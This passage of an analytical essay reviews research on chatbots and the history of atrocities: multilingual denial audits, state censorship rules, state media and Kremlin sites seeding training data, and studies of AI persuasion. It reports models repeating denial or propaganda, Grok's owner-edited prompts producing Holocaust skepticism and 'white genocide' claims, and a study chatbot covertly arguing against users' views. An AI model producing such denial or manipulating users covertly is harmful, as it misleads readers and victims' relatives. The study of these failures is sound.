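*From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial* (Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues, 2025) tested five stronger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024. It used nine yes-or-no questions about each of four atrocities: the Holodomor (the 1932–33 famine in Soviet Ukraine), the Holocaust, the Khmer Rouge's crimes in Cambodia and the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. Most questions concerned deniers' claims. The models received each question in English and in one other language (Ukrainian, German, Khmer or French) and had to justify their answers.

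Of 370 answers, 37 were wrong. Two of the errors were about the Holodomor, five about the Holocaust, ten about Rwanda and twenty about Cambodia. Eighteen of the Cambodian errors were in Khmer, in which about a third of the answers were wrong. Ulloa and colleagues cite an estimate that Khmer makes up 0.12 per cent of web content, against 20 per cent for English. But the scarcity of Khmer content cannot be the whole explanation, since Ukrainian makes up only 0.44 per cent and the models did about as well in it as in English.

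Some answers in Khmer repeated political claims. Llama, Meta's model, blamed the genocide on the Vietnamese and called them "Yuon", a derogatory Khmer word. Other answers portrayed the Khmer Rouge as patriots who had made minor mistakes. Cambodian politicians still dispute Vietnam's role, so a Cambodian who asked in Khmer might have received one side's propaganda presented as fact. Mixtral, a French model, could barely write Khmer and once replied only "Angkor Wat".

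The total of 37 depends on a disputable answer key. When asked in German whether the estimate of 80,000 dead at the Majdanek camp was exaggerated, Google's Gemini said that it was, slightly, because one historian had counted 78,000. This counted as an error. Llama's answers on whether Tutsi forces committed genocide against Hutu in eastern Zaire in 1996 and 1997 also counted as errors, because Llama treated the question as unresolved and the key accepts only "no". A UN inquiry reported in 2010 that a court might find some of those attacks to be genocide. Ulloa and colleagues concede that Llama's answers were not inaccurate and that they clashed with the Rwandan government's official account, which the key happens to favour on this question.

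The preprint's answer key also gives "no" as the right answer to whether the Khmer Rouge committed genocide against the Vietnamese in Cambodia. The Khmer Rouge tribunal found that they did, as Ulloa and colleagues themselves note. Unless this is only a misprint, some of the answers about Cambodia that were marked wrong were correct. When the researchers repeated the test four months later, 96 per cent of the yes-or-no answers stayed the same, but repeating the test would not correct a mistake in the key.

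### Omission and softening

Yes-or-no questions reveal little about what a model leaves out when it writes at length, so Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, tested models on the kinds of text people actually request. They collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and wrote two short accounts of each, a factual one based on mainstream scholarship and a revisionist one that a government or movement had promoted. They asked five small or mid-sized models to write about every event in eleven formats, including a plain answer, a textbook chapter, a museum label, a commemorative speech and a fact check. Three other models then judged by majority vote whether each answer was closer to the factual account.

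Judges gave the answers that failed this first test a score from 1 to 4, where 4 is the closest to the truth. Suppose that a model has to write a museum label on the Holodomor. The factual account would say that Soviet policy caused the famine, that it killed millions of people in Ukraine and that the authorities stopped peasants from leaving the affected areas. These invented sentences show what each score means:

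| Score | Type of failure | What the label might say |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Endorsement: the false version appears as fact | "Drought caused the shortages of 1932–33. The man-made famine is a Western myth." |
| 2 | Omission or softening | "Rural Ukraine went through serious hardship while farming was being modernised." |
| 3 | False balance | "Some people blame Soviet policy for the famine, and others blame the weather." |
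| 4 | Minor error or hedging | "Soviet grain seizures seem to have contributed to a famine that killed millions in Ukraine." |

The sentence that scores 2 is probably the most useful to a government, because it omits the deaths and who was responsible for them but contains no false date or number that a visitor could catch.

The models did fairly well when the request was neutral and badly when it pushed for the revisionist version:

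| Model | Non-factual answers, neutral request | Non-factual answers, revisionist version requested |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

Outright endorsement was rare in response to neutral requests. It made up 4.2 per cent of Mistral-7B's failures, or about one in 75 of all its answers, and less for the other models. Omission and softening were the most common failures overall and accounted for more than half of GPT-4.1-mini's, but Grok-3-mini produced false balance more often.

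The four least accurate formats were commemorative speeches, museum labels, social media posts and debate arguments. Fact checks, structured data records and textbook chapters were the most accurate. Ortu and colleagues suggest that short or persuasive formats encourage omission. Length cannot explain the result for speeches, because the models were asked for 350 to 400 words, about the same as for news articles, which were not among the worst. A more likely reason is that the speeches in the training data are evasive, because officials who speak at memorials often avoid naming the perpetrators. If so, the kinds of text most needed for memorialisation are among the least accurate that models produce.

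One of the museum labels shows how the wording of a request can contribute to an error. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded near Kyshtym in the Urals and spread radiation over many villages. The Soviet authorities concealed the accident. The request asked for a label on "a significant industrial accident" in the Soviet Union that year, without naming the place. The model invented a dam burst that drowned hundreds of people. Naming Kyshtym in the request might have prevented this.

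Accuracy also varied by country. The models failed on 38 per cent of answers about Guinea, which had 50 events in the set, but on 11 per cent of those about Germany, which had 75. Ortu and colleagues think a shortage of good English-language sources may be one reason. The figures for Rwanda and Cambodia rest on one and two events, too few to support a conclusion.

The audit's scoring has several weaknesses. No professional historian helped write the accounts or judge the answers. The judges often disagreed, and their estimates of GPT-4.1-mini's failure rate under neutral requests ranged from 8 to 28 per cent. Five graduate students mostly agreed with the majority of the judges, but they checked only 30 of more than 27,000 neutral answers.

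The judges also had to penalise a death toll that was too low but accept one that was too high, as long as it reflected the severity of the event. A model that still gave the old figure of four million deaths at Auschwitz could pass this audit, though Ulloa and colleagues would count it as wrong. The audit would miss most inflated tolls, which are a common form of distortion and featured in Serbian claims about Jasenovac before the Yugoslav wars.

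### Models released in 2026

The 2026 audit by Ortu and colleagues tested older models that were far from the strongest available. Tests of newer models suggest progress on some kinds of falsehood. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026, and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote the 30 questions used in the test. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots.

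Other results are less encouraging. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) found that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24 per cent of the time. The difference between languages also persists in recent models. Several of those that Guey and colleagues tested in June 2026, such as GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were only months old. The Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish organisation, found that every leading chatbot it tested was worse at recognising and rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English, according to The Jerusalem Post's *ADL: World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian*. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026), which tests models on Polish school-leaving exams, cites two earlier benchmarks in which models did worse on history outside the English-speaking world.

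None of these tests measured how accurately the new models describe past atrocities. These models probably invent witnesses less freely than Bard did, especially when they search the web before answering. But the studies of inventions and climate claims show that two of the underlying causes, the influence of language and the tendency to give way to the user, persisted in models that people were using in 2026. Makhortykh still warned that August of "routine Holocaust distortion", meaning errors that arise from ordinary questions. Softening may last longer than invention, because a web search can correct a wrong date but will not necessarily make a model name the perpetrators in a speech. Anyone can also still download older models such as Mistral-7B, which had the highest failure rate in the audit.

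### When the user asks for the partisan version

Ortu and colleagues call the jump to between 81 and 97 per cent a "systemic robustness failure". They asked the models, for instance, to write from a patriotic perspective or to defend a country against false accusations. It is debatable whether this is a failure, since the models were following the user's instructions.

People can have good reasons to request a revisionist text. A teacher who wants pupils to take apart the Soviet denial of the famine needs a convincing example of it, and a novelist may need a character who believes it. Students in debating clubs practise defending positions they reject. Ortu and colleagues had to write 500 revisionist accounts before they could run their audit. A model that never produced such text could not help with much of the work of countering it.

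The audit grades debates awkwardly. The user asked for one paragraph in favour of a disputed claim and one against it, but the judges had to fail any answer that did not leave the reader convinced of the factual version. A model that did only what the user asked therefore failed. Debates made up one in eleven answers, so this rule could account for much of the lowest failure rates under neutral requests.

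It cannot explain the results for revisionist requests. Readers expect the writer to take a side in four of the eleven formats (debates, speeches, social media posts and policy briefs). Even if GPT-4.1-mini, which had the lowest failure rate, failed every time in those four, it must still have failed about 70 per cent of the time in the other seven to reach 80.7 per cent overall. Those seven include textbook chapters, museum labels and fact checks, which people read for the facts. A fact check that confirms a lie misleads its readers, whoever requested it.

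However, a model can seldom tell from a request where the text will end up. If a teacher requests a denial for a lesson and a pupil posts it online without the worksheet, it looks the same as a sincere one. A model can reduce this risk by attributing the claims ("Soviet officials insisted that..."), which suits most lessons but not a novel or a debate. It could also refuse the request, but that has drawbacks too.

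The argument that language models make propaganda cheaper does not depend on whether compliance counts as a failure. Musser estimated that a model begins to save a propagandist money once about a quarter of its drafts are usable. The audit suggests that even the most resistant of these five models would clear that threshold for revisionist history. The two measures differ, since a "non-factual" answer may still be too balanced for a propagandist to use, and Ortu and colleagues did not report how many were. But a campaign could discard half of the answers and still have plenty to publish.

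## How states and owners shape what models say about the past

Governments and companies can slant what chatbots tell every user about a massacre, whereas a user who asks for a partisan account changes only the answer they receive. They can impose rules on developers, publish large amounts of online material that models learn from or look up, or give a chatbot standing instructions. Readers are less likely to notice this slant because they did not ask for it.

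### Rules for Chinese developers

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. According to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), the measures require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. CEIAS, a research institute on Asia, counts 611 services that had registered by November 2025.

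A technical standard from February 2024 sets out how to test models against these rules. Developers must write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it has to refuse 95 per cent of them. They must also write 500 that it should answer, on subjects including Chinese history and "heroes and martyrs", and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those. The government therefore wants models to give acceptable answers on some subjects as well as refuse questions on others.

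Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, using 100 separate conversations for most models. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models' refusal rates ranged from 10 per cent (ChatGLM) to 60 per cent (BaiChuan), with DeepSeek at 36 per cent. No other model refused more than 3 per cent of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel peace laureate who died in Chinese custody in 2017, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

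BaiChuan refused questions about democratic movements more often than questions in any other category. That category includes the massacre of June 1989, when Chinese troops killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, while clearing protesters from central Beijing. The model rarely refused questions about historical disasters, such as the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward and killed tens of millions. The other Chinese models showed a similar pattern.

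A low refusal rate does not mean that the models describe the famine accurately, because a model that repeats the party's version has not refused. That version can easily enter through the wording of a question. In Pan and Xu's supplement, the English question uses the term "Great Chinese Famine", but the Chinese one uses the official euphemism, "three years of difficulty". Such differences in wording also make the study's comparison between languages less exact than it looks.

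Several of Pan and Xu's results suggest that regulation causes the refusals, though they do not claim to have proved it. The gap between Chinese and other models shrank on less sensitive subjects, so weaker technology cannot explain all of it. Chinese-language training text cannot explain all of it either, because the Chinese models also refused often in English. ChatGLM, which came out before the Measures took effect, refused least, but it is a single model with academic origins. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test, changing only the country in otherwise identical political requests. Chinese models refused more often when the country was China.

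An evasive answer, which *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) calls "soft" censorship, is harder to notice than a refusal unless the user puts the same question to a model from another country. Asking the same model in another language may not reveal the evasion. The study cites tests in which the restrictions in DeepSeek's R1 persisted across languages and passed to smaller models that developers had trained on its answers. A foreign company that builds a history app on one of these models could import the restrictions without knowing it.

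Silence about the 1989 Tiananmen killings does not fit the definition of instrumentalisation well, because it protects the Chinese Communist Party's rule in general rather than serving a specific, time-limited goal. It still harms the victims' relatives, some of whom, as the Tiananmen Mothers, have spent more than thirty years asking the government for a full account.

### Russia, from silence to an official answer

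In May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, the head of Russia's presidential Human Rights Council, complained that Russian voice assistants would not answer the question "What happened in Bucha?". Russian soldiers had killed hundreds of civilians in that town near Kyiv in March 2022. When Fadeyev tried ChatGPT, it gave both sides' accounts. He thought the Russian companies' reluctance concerned "the nation's attitude to its history", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia’s Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants* (2024). Igor Ashmanov, another council member, said that a child should get only one answer to any question, including those about history.

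Yandex, which makes Alice, the best-known Russian assistant, had good reason to keep quiet. Since March 2022, Russian law has punished spreading "false information" about the army with up to 15 years in prison, and a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years for a video about Bucha.

Alice later began to answer, at least in Russian. In a study published in January 2026, Ihor Samokhodskyi, the founder of Policy Genome, tested six models on seven well-documented facts about the war, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Respublica reports that Alice endorsed the Kremlin's version in six of its seven Russian answers, including the claim that the Bucha massacre was staged. It mostly refused to answer in English.

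Seven answers are not enough to establish that Yandex gave in to Fadeyev. Alice may have learned the staged version from Russian-language web pages, since the law on false information has driven other versions off Russian sites. The refusals are better evidence of a deliberate choice. According to Respublica, Alice replaces some answers with a fixed sentence about topics on which it "may be mistaken", and a model does not learn to do that from news articles. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two other Russian models, YandexGPT and GigaChat, refused very often in Russian, and more often about Russian-born politicians than about others. Its count of refusals includes some cases in which a model did not recognise the person.

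A Russian user who sees the fixed sentence knows that something is missing, but nothing warns a user who reads that Bucha was staged. That user would have to ask a foreign model or look up the UN's investigation to learn that this is false.

### State media in the training data

A government can also influence models that it does not regulate. The Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripted articles. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared about 730,000 scripted or state-approved articles with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million of the CulturaX documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with the articles. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention certain leaders or party institutions,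 the share reached 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copies.

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text affects a model's answers by further training Llama 2, an open model trained on little Chinese text, on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect.

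Companies keep their training data secret, so the evidence on commercial models is indirect. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for questions on other subjects. The researchers then looked at 37 countries, each home to most of the world's speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. Both patterns held when the researchers repeated the tests on newer models.

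The Llama experiment shows that state text can change a model's answers. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they only infer that it explains the behaviour of ChatGPT or Claude, because people may also write more warmly about their own country without state influence. They asked about leaders and institutions rather than atrocities. Their 37 countries include Turkey and Serbia, so a question in Turkish about the Armenian genocide might draw on more officially approved text than the same question in English, but they did not test this. A user can check by asking in two languages and comparing which victims and perpetrators each answer names. The sources listed under an answer are less helpful because they cover only what the chatbot looked up, not what it learned in training.

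A government that scripts newspapers for its own citizens gains some influence over chatbots as a by-product, which is not instrumentalisation. Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has been mostly unintentional so far, but they fear that governments will now begin to seek it on purpose.

### Whether Kremlin sites seed chatbots

Some researchers think Russia already tries to shape what chatbots say. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in many languages. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming". In March, in a report that Meduza (2025) quotes, NewsGuard accused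 the network of "deliberately infiltrating" the data that chatbots retrieve. It found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of answers.

Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. On 22 April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions based on Kremlin claims, four times in each of two cities, Manchester and Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5 per cent) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8 per cent) cited Pravda sites, and only four of those used the site to support the claim.

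All 34 citations came in response to narrow questions about details that reputable media had not covered, including questions about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. Questions about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the network had successfully groomed the chatbots, they would have cited its sites in response to all kinds of question. They conclude that data voids, the gaps in reliable information that also led Bard into error about Liubar, explain the citations better than manipulation does. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting some answers that flagged the claim as disinformation.

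Their finding is good evidence that the network had little success with ordinary questions in the spring of 2025, but weaker evidence about what the network is trying to do. A propagandist who wanted to influence chatbots would have good reason to publish on subjects nobody else covers, and this would produce the same pattern of citations. Alyukov and colleagues accept that somebody can create a data void artificially. They also asked questions only in English, and mostly observed what chatbots looked up on the web, which doesn't capture the influence of text used in training because chatbots don't cite it.

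Later work has not settled the matter. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found the network's articles in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that developers use for training text, and concludes that the network almost certainly aims to influence models. But finding the articles there does not show how much they change answers. Euronews (2026) describes an audit of chatbots' answers to questions about claims from a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. The chatbots rejected the claims in 52 per cent of answers, and in another 31 per cent discussed the subject without telling users that the outlet was under sanctions. GPT-4.1 mini cited the outlet as evidence for an invented atrocity, the supply of processed human meat to Ukrainian army warehouses.

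For massacres, gaps in the available sources matter more than whether propagandists intend to influence chatbots. A few hundred propaganda pages will hardly change what a chatbot says about Auschwitz, but a single ministry website could supply the whole answer about a little-known killing in a small town. Users can protect themselves by opening the links, and have reason to be suspicious if every source for a striking detail leads back to the same publisher.

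### Grok and its instructions

Most chatbots receive a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation and that users do not normally see. The chatbot's owner can edit this prompt in minutes and affect every user's conversations at once, without waiting for training data to change.

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Musk had often promoted the claim that white South Africans face genocide, which South African courts and crime figures do not support. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt so that it would give a particular response on a political topic, but did not name the person. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts and to review changes more strictly.

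Around the same time, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok gave the figure of six million but said it was "skeptical" of that figure without primary evidence, saying that numbers can be manipulated for political purposes. Primary evidence is abundant and includes German deportation records and censuses from before and after the war. Grok later attributed its answer to the same unauthorised change. This is plausible, but the chatbot has no access to the reasons for its own output, and xAI's public statement did not mention the Holocaust.

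In July 2025, after xAI changed Grok's instructions again, the chatbot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company apologised and said that for 16 hours faulty instructions had made Grok imitate the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. xAI blamed instructions to be blunt, not to fear offending people and to match the tone of the post, none of which mentioned Hitler. If xAI's account is right, an owner can accidentally make a model praise a perpetrator through instructions about style.

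In November 2025 Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. French prosecutors added Grok's post to an investigation of X. Grok was replying under a denier's post, so it may have been agreeing with what it was shown rather than following an instruction.

None of the Holocaust statements looks like instrumentalisation, because Musk gained nothing from them and xAI disowned the worst. The South African episode comes closer. Somebody deliberately inserted an alleged atrocity into Grok's answers a week before President Trump confronted South Africa's president with the same allegation at the White House, but nobody outside xAI knows who did it or why. Users noticed only because the instruction made Grok talk about South Africa even under posts about sport. They might never have noticed an instruction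 that applied only to questions about South Africa. Published prompts help outsiders detect such instructions, provided they are the prompts the company actually uses.

Grokipedia, an online encyclopaedia that xAI launched in October 2025, makes an owner's influence more permanent. It began with about 885,000 articles, many adapted from Wikipedia. Grok writes and revises the text, and readers can only suggest changes. Musk promised an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considers biased to the left. The historian Richard Evans told *The Guardian* that the article on Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, repeated falsehoods Speer had spread about himself, even though a 2017 biography had corrected them. This need not reflect any instruction from Musk, since Speer's memoirs were bestsellers and their version of events is widespread online. But on Wikipedia, a volunteer could correct the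 article directly and leave a public record of the change.

In January 2026 *The Guardian* found that ChatGPT had cited Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia owned by a different company, in several answers, including one about Evans.

### One memory or several

Taha Yasseri argues in *The Memory Machine* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that language models will standardise collective memory. A model favours the most probable wording, so it tends to repeat the dominant account and drop minority ones. People publish its answers, developers train new models on them, and the range of accounts narrows further. Readers who see the same account everywhere then take it for a consensus. The opposite prediction is that governments will build or regulate their own models, and that Russians, Chinese and Americans will each get a version of the past that confirms what their state already teaches.

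The same data partly support both predictions. In the study by Guey and colleagues, the most famous inventors came up regardless of the language, as Yasseri would expect, while less famous ones came up more often in their own language than in others. This advantage was larger for inventors whose countries had honoured them with more holidays, banknotes, statues and similar tributes, although inventors with no such tributes also had an advantage. Official commemoration may therefore already influence what models say in a national language.

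*A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) found a similar split on more sensitive subjects. Models agreed almost perfectly in all languages about a statement on the Holocaust in Romania, but their answers in Hungarian departed from the consensus about the population of Transylvania, which Hungary lost to Romania after the First World War.

Little is lost when models agree about the Holocaust. Salvioli wanted the findings of courts and commissions to be a minimum that no government may deny, and models that repeat those findings everywhere help achieve this. Standardisation does harm when it leaves out local events and the disagreements that "dialogic truth" requires. Yasseri gives no measurements of that harm, and his feedback loop is still a hypothesis when applied to history.

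The case for fragmentation is stronger where a state can also keep rival models out. China has blocked ChatGPT since 2023, so most Chinese users depend on models that have passed the government's assessment. Democracies also make choices about what models learn, though more openly. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains that the developers of TildeOpen, a model for European languages, filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data by website and topic because Russian law suppresses alternatives to it. Their reasoning is sound, but they too had to decide which Russian accounts of the past the model would learn.

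However, models do not correspond neatly to countries. Developers outside China build on Chinese models, and people in small countries mostly use foreign ones. The Khmer answers that Ulloa and colleagues collected suggest that a single foreign model can also give conflicting accounts of the past in different languages.

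## Whether generated history changes beliefs

The argument's third premise is that the extra content reaches people, and the fourth is that it changes what they believe or support. The overall effect is the share of people reached multiplied by the average change among them. If a third of voters watch a film about a massacre and it shifts their views by three points on average, the average across all voters shifts by one point. Most experiments pay people to read or watch something, so they test only the fourth premise. Few of these experiments deal with the past, and even fewer deal with an atrocity.

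### What commemoration itself does

There is little reason to fear AI-generated imitations of museums and state campaigns unless the real ones can change opinions. In *Do transitional justice museums persuade visitors?*, Balcells, Palanza and Voytas (2020) ran an experiment at the Museum of Memory and Human Rights in Santiago, which commemorates the victims of Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship in Chile. In March 2017 they randomly assigned 502 university students who had never visited the museum either to spend an hour there or to answer questions in a computer lab. Students learned their group only on arrival, so the 269 who turned up had not chosen the museum.

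Visitors left more satisfied with democracy, by 0.14 points on a four-point scale, and more willing to compensate victims. Their support for a military government fell by 11 per cent, and by 17 per cent among those on the right. Right-leaning students were more likely to call the museum biased, but their answers changed too. Visitors also became more willing to pardon the perpetrators, which is hard to explain as an attempt to please the researchers. Only 13 per cent said the information was new to them. Visitors reported more fear, disgust and guilt than the control group, and Balcells and colleagues suspect that these emotions caused much of the change in their views.

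A museum display describes how a body of the Catholic Church helped the dictatorship's victims, and visitors left trusting the church more, by 0.18 points. Curators can probably raise trust in an institution by choosing to exhibit its good deeds, and a government that commissions a museum could ask them to exhibit the ruling party's.

Balcells and colleagues questioned the students again after one week, eight weeks and 24 weeks. Most differences were still in the same direction, but they became statistically weaker after the first week. Only 131 people answered the last survey, too few to tell whether the effects lasted six months or faded. The control group saw no exhibition, so the experiment also did not test whether a slanted museum would persuade as well as an honest one.

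A study in Belfast had a different result. Nearly 1,400 people took part in focus groups and experiments on the Ulster Museum's exhibition about the Troubles, the conflict in Northern Ireland that ended in 1998. The exhibition stirred emotions but did not change minds, according to PoliSciData's *How a Northern Ireland Museum Evokes Emotion Without Changing Minds*. Balcells and colleagues had warned that Chile might be a special case because most of the blame there falls on one side, but two museums are too few to confirm that explanation.

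Most people encounter official memory in the news rather than in a museum. In *The political economy of collective memories*, Belmonte and Rochlitz (2019) studied a campaign that the Russian government ran in state media from 2003 to remind people of the 1990s, a decade of economic collapse rather than an atrocity. They used data from national television and radio and from 3,832 regional and local newspapers to compare regions that had suffered more in the 1990s with regions that had suffered less. Once the campaign began, the harder-hit regions voted more for the government and less for the liberal opposition. The newspaper campaign had a stronger effect where there was less political competition and where the governor belonged to the ruling party, United Russia.

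This was not an experiment, and other changes in the same years could explain the result. Oil income was rising, and voters in the poorest regions may have rewarded the government for the recovery. A loyal governor could also deliver votes through pressure or fraud. Still, the timing makes it plausible that a painful memory affects votes mainly when someone keeps bringing it up.

### Generated articles, summaries and conversations

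The GPT-3 experiment that Musser cited was the first large test of AI propaganda, though it is now mostly of historical interest. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six articles from covert campaigns that originated in Russia or Iran and had GPT-3 write new ones making the same claims. They then surveyed 8,221 Americans. Of those who had read no article, 24.4 per cent agreed with a typical claim, compared with 47.4 per cent of those who had read an original article and 43.5 per cent of those who had read a GPT-3 article. The difference between the original and GPT-3 articles became statistically insignificant when they left out the two generated articles that did not make the intended claim. The later DCWeekly survey also found AI articles about as persuasive as the ones they replaced.

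One of the six claims was that the United States had faked reports of a Syrian chemical attack to justify striking an air base. This claim evidently refers to the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, which killed more than 80 people and which UN investigators attributed to the Syrian government. The experiment therefore included atrocity denial. The results varied only slightly by topic, so the denial seems to have persuaded people about as well as the claims about sanctions did. But Goldstein and colleagues asked for opinions immediately after respondents read the text, and most respondents had probably never thought about the subject before.

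Two studies by a group at Yale and Rutgers deal with AI-written history directly, though not with atrocities. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests for courses on ethnic minorities. Some read Wikipedia's account, while others read one by GPT-4o, written either in its ordinary style or with a deliberate liberal or conservative slant. All the accounts were factually accurate. Readers then rated their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

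Readers of Wikipedia's account averaged 3.47, compared with 3.57 for GPT-4o's ordinary account, 3.67 for its liberal one and 3.36 for its conservative one. Shu and colleagues describe the difference between Wikipedia's account and GPT-4o's ordinary one as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one. That overstates a difference of 0.1 points, or 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average). The liberal slant affected readers of every political leaning, but the conservative slant had a clear effect only on conservatives.

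The companion study, *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), found that readers remembered more facts from AI summaries than from human-written ones, even when the AI summaries were slanted. In the first of its two experiments, however, ChatGPT was given the test questions and answers before writing, so the comparison favoured it. Readers can therefore learn more facts while their views shift further to one side. An exhibition that shows 1943 accurately but stops before 1945 could have the same effect. Whether the effect would be as large for a massacre is uncertain. People whose families lived through one would probably be harder to persuade than Americans reading about a forgotten strike, but readers in a distant country might not be.

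Chatbots can also respond to a person's objections. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people in Britain discussed policy questions by text with either an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters moved agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. In a separate test, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

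The AI's advantage came mostly from the amount of information it gave. Its replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. None of this concerned history, so it applies to atrocities only by analogy. But arguments about a massacre also depend on names, dates and numbers that few people can check during a conversation. The AI's advantage was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, which is a reason to worry more about obscure atrocities than about famous ones.

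### Eight weeks of hints

All these experiments ensured that participants saw the message. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) left that to chance. They built a chatbot, let 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks, and then split the voters into three groups. For the next eight weeks, the first group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever it could do so naturally in conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

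The hints moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. Expressed as votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hints' effect was 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the conversation's effect was 21 points.

The effect was small partly because few users encountered the argument. Velez and colleagues had chosen a subject that touches on jobs and money, but after five weeks only a third of the first group had encountered the argument. They then added economic news and suggested questions to the site, but 40 per cent still never encountered it. The argument was also weak. Assignment to the first group raised the share of people who encountered it by 51 percentage points, and the estimated effect on those people was 0.068 standard deviations. Multiplying the two gives roughly the overall effect of 0.034. Reaching everybody would only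 have doubled that, to less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A typical hint was 54 words long, compared with 212 words on the subject in the open conversation.

The result suggests that a chatbot's owner would have difficulty spreading a view of the Rwandan genocide by dropping hints into conversations about other subjects. There would be even fewer opportunities to do so, and users might notice. Participants in the experiment rated the hinting chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. But when a user asks about the genocide, the whole answer is about it. Shu and colleagues tested a situation closer to this one and found that GPT-4o's ordinary slant had about four times the effect of the hints, though the effect was still small and they measured it immediately afterwards.

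### The attention objection

Velez and colleagues' result also supports a broader objection to the third premise:

1. People have limited time for politics and history, and generative tools do not give them more.
2. There was already far more material than anyone could read or watch.
3. People mostly choose sources they know and subjects they care about.
4. So a new item about an atrocity either goes unseen or takes the place of another item, often one with the same slant.
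5. So producing more of it adds little influence.

There is good evidence for the first three steps. OpenAI found no post from the pro-Kagame network with more than nine reactions. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis in which elections and voting made up about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with the chatbot Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. Past atrocities presumably come up less often.

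The fourth step of the objection is weaker. An invented biography of a Holocaust victim may replace a real one from the Auschwitz Memorial, so that people read as much as before, but what they read is worse. The objection also relies on plenty of material already existing. There is little in the data voids around little-known massacres, so new material matters most there.

Governments can also compel attention, since pupils have to read textbooks and go on school trips, but they could do that before generative AI existed.

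### Fit, timing and repetition

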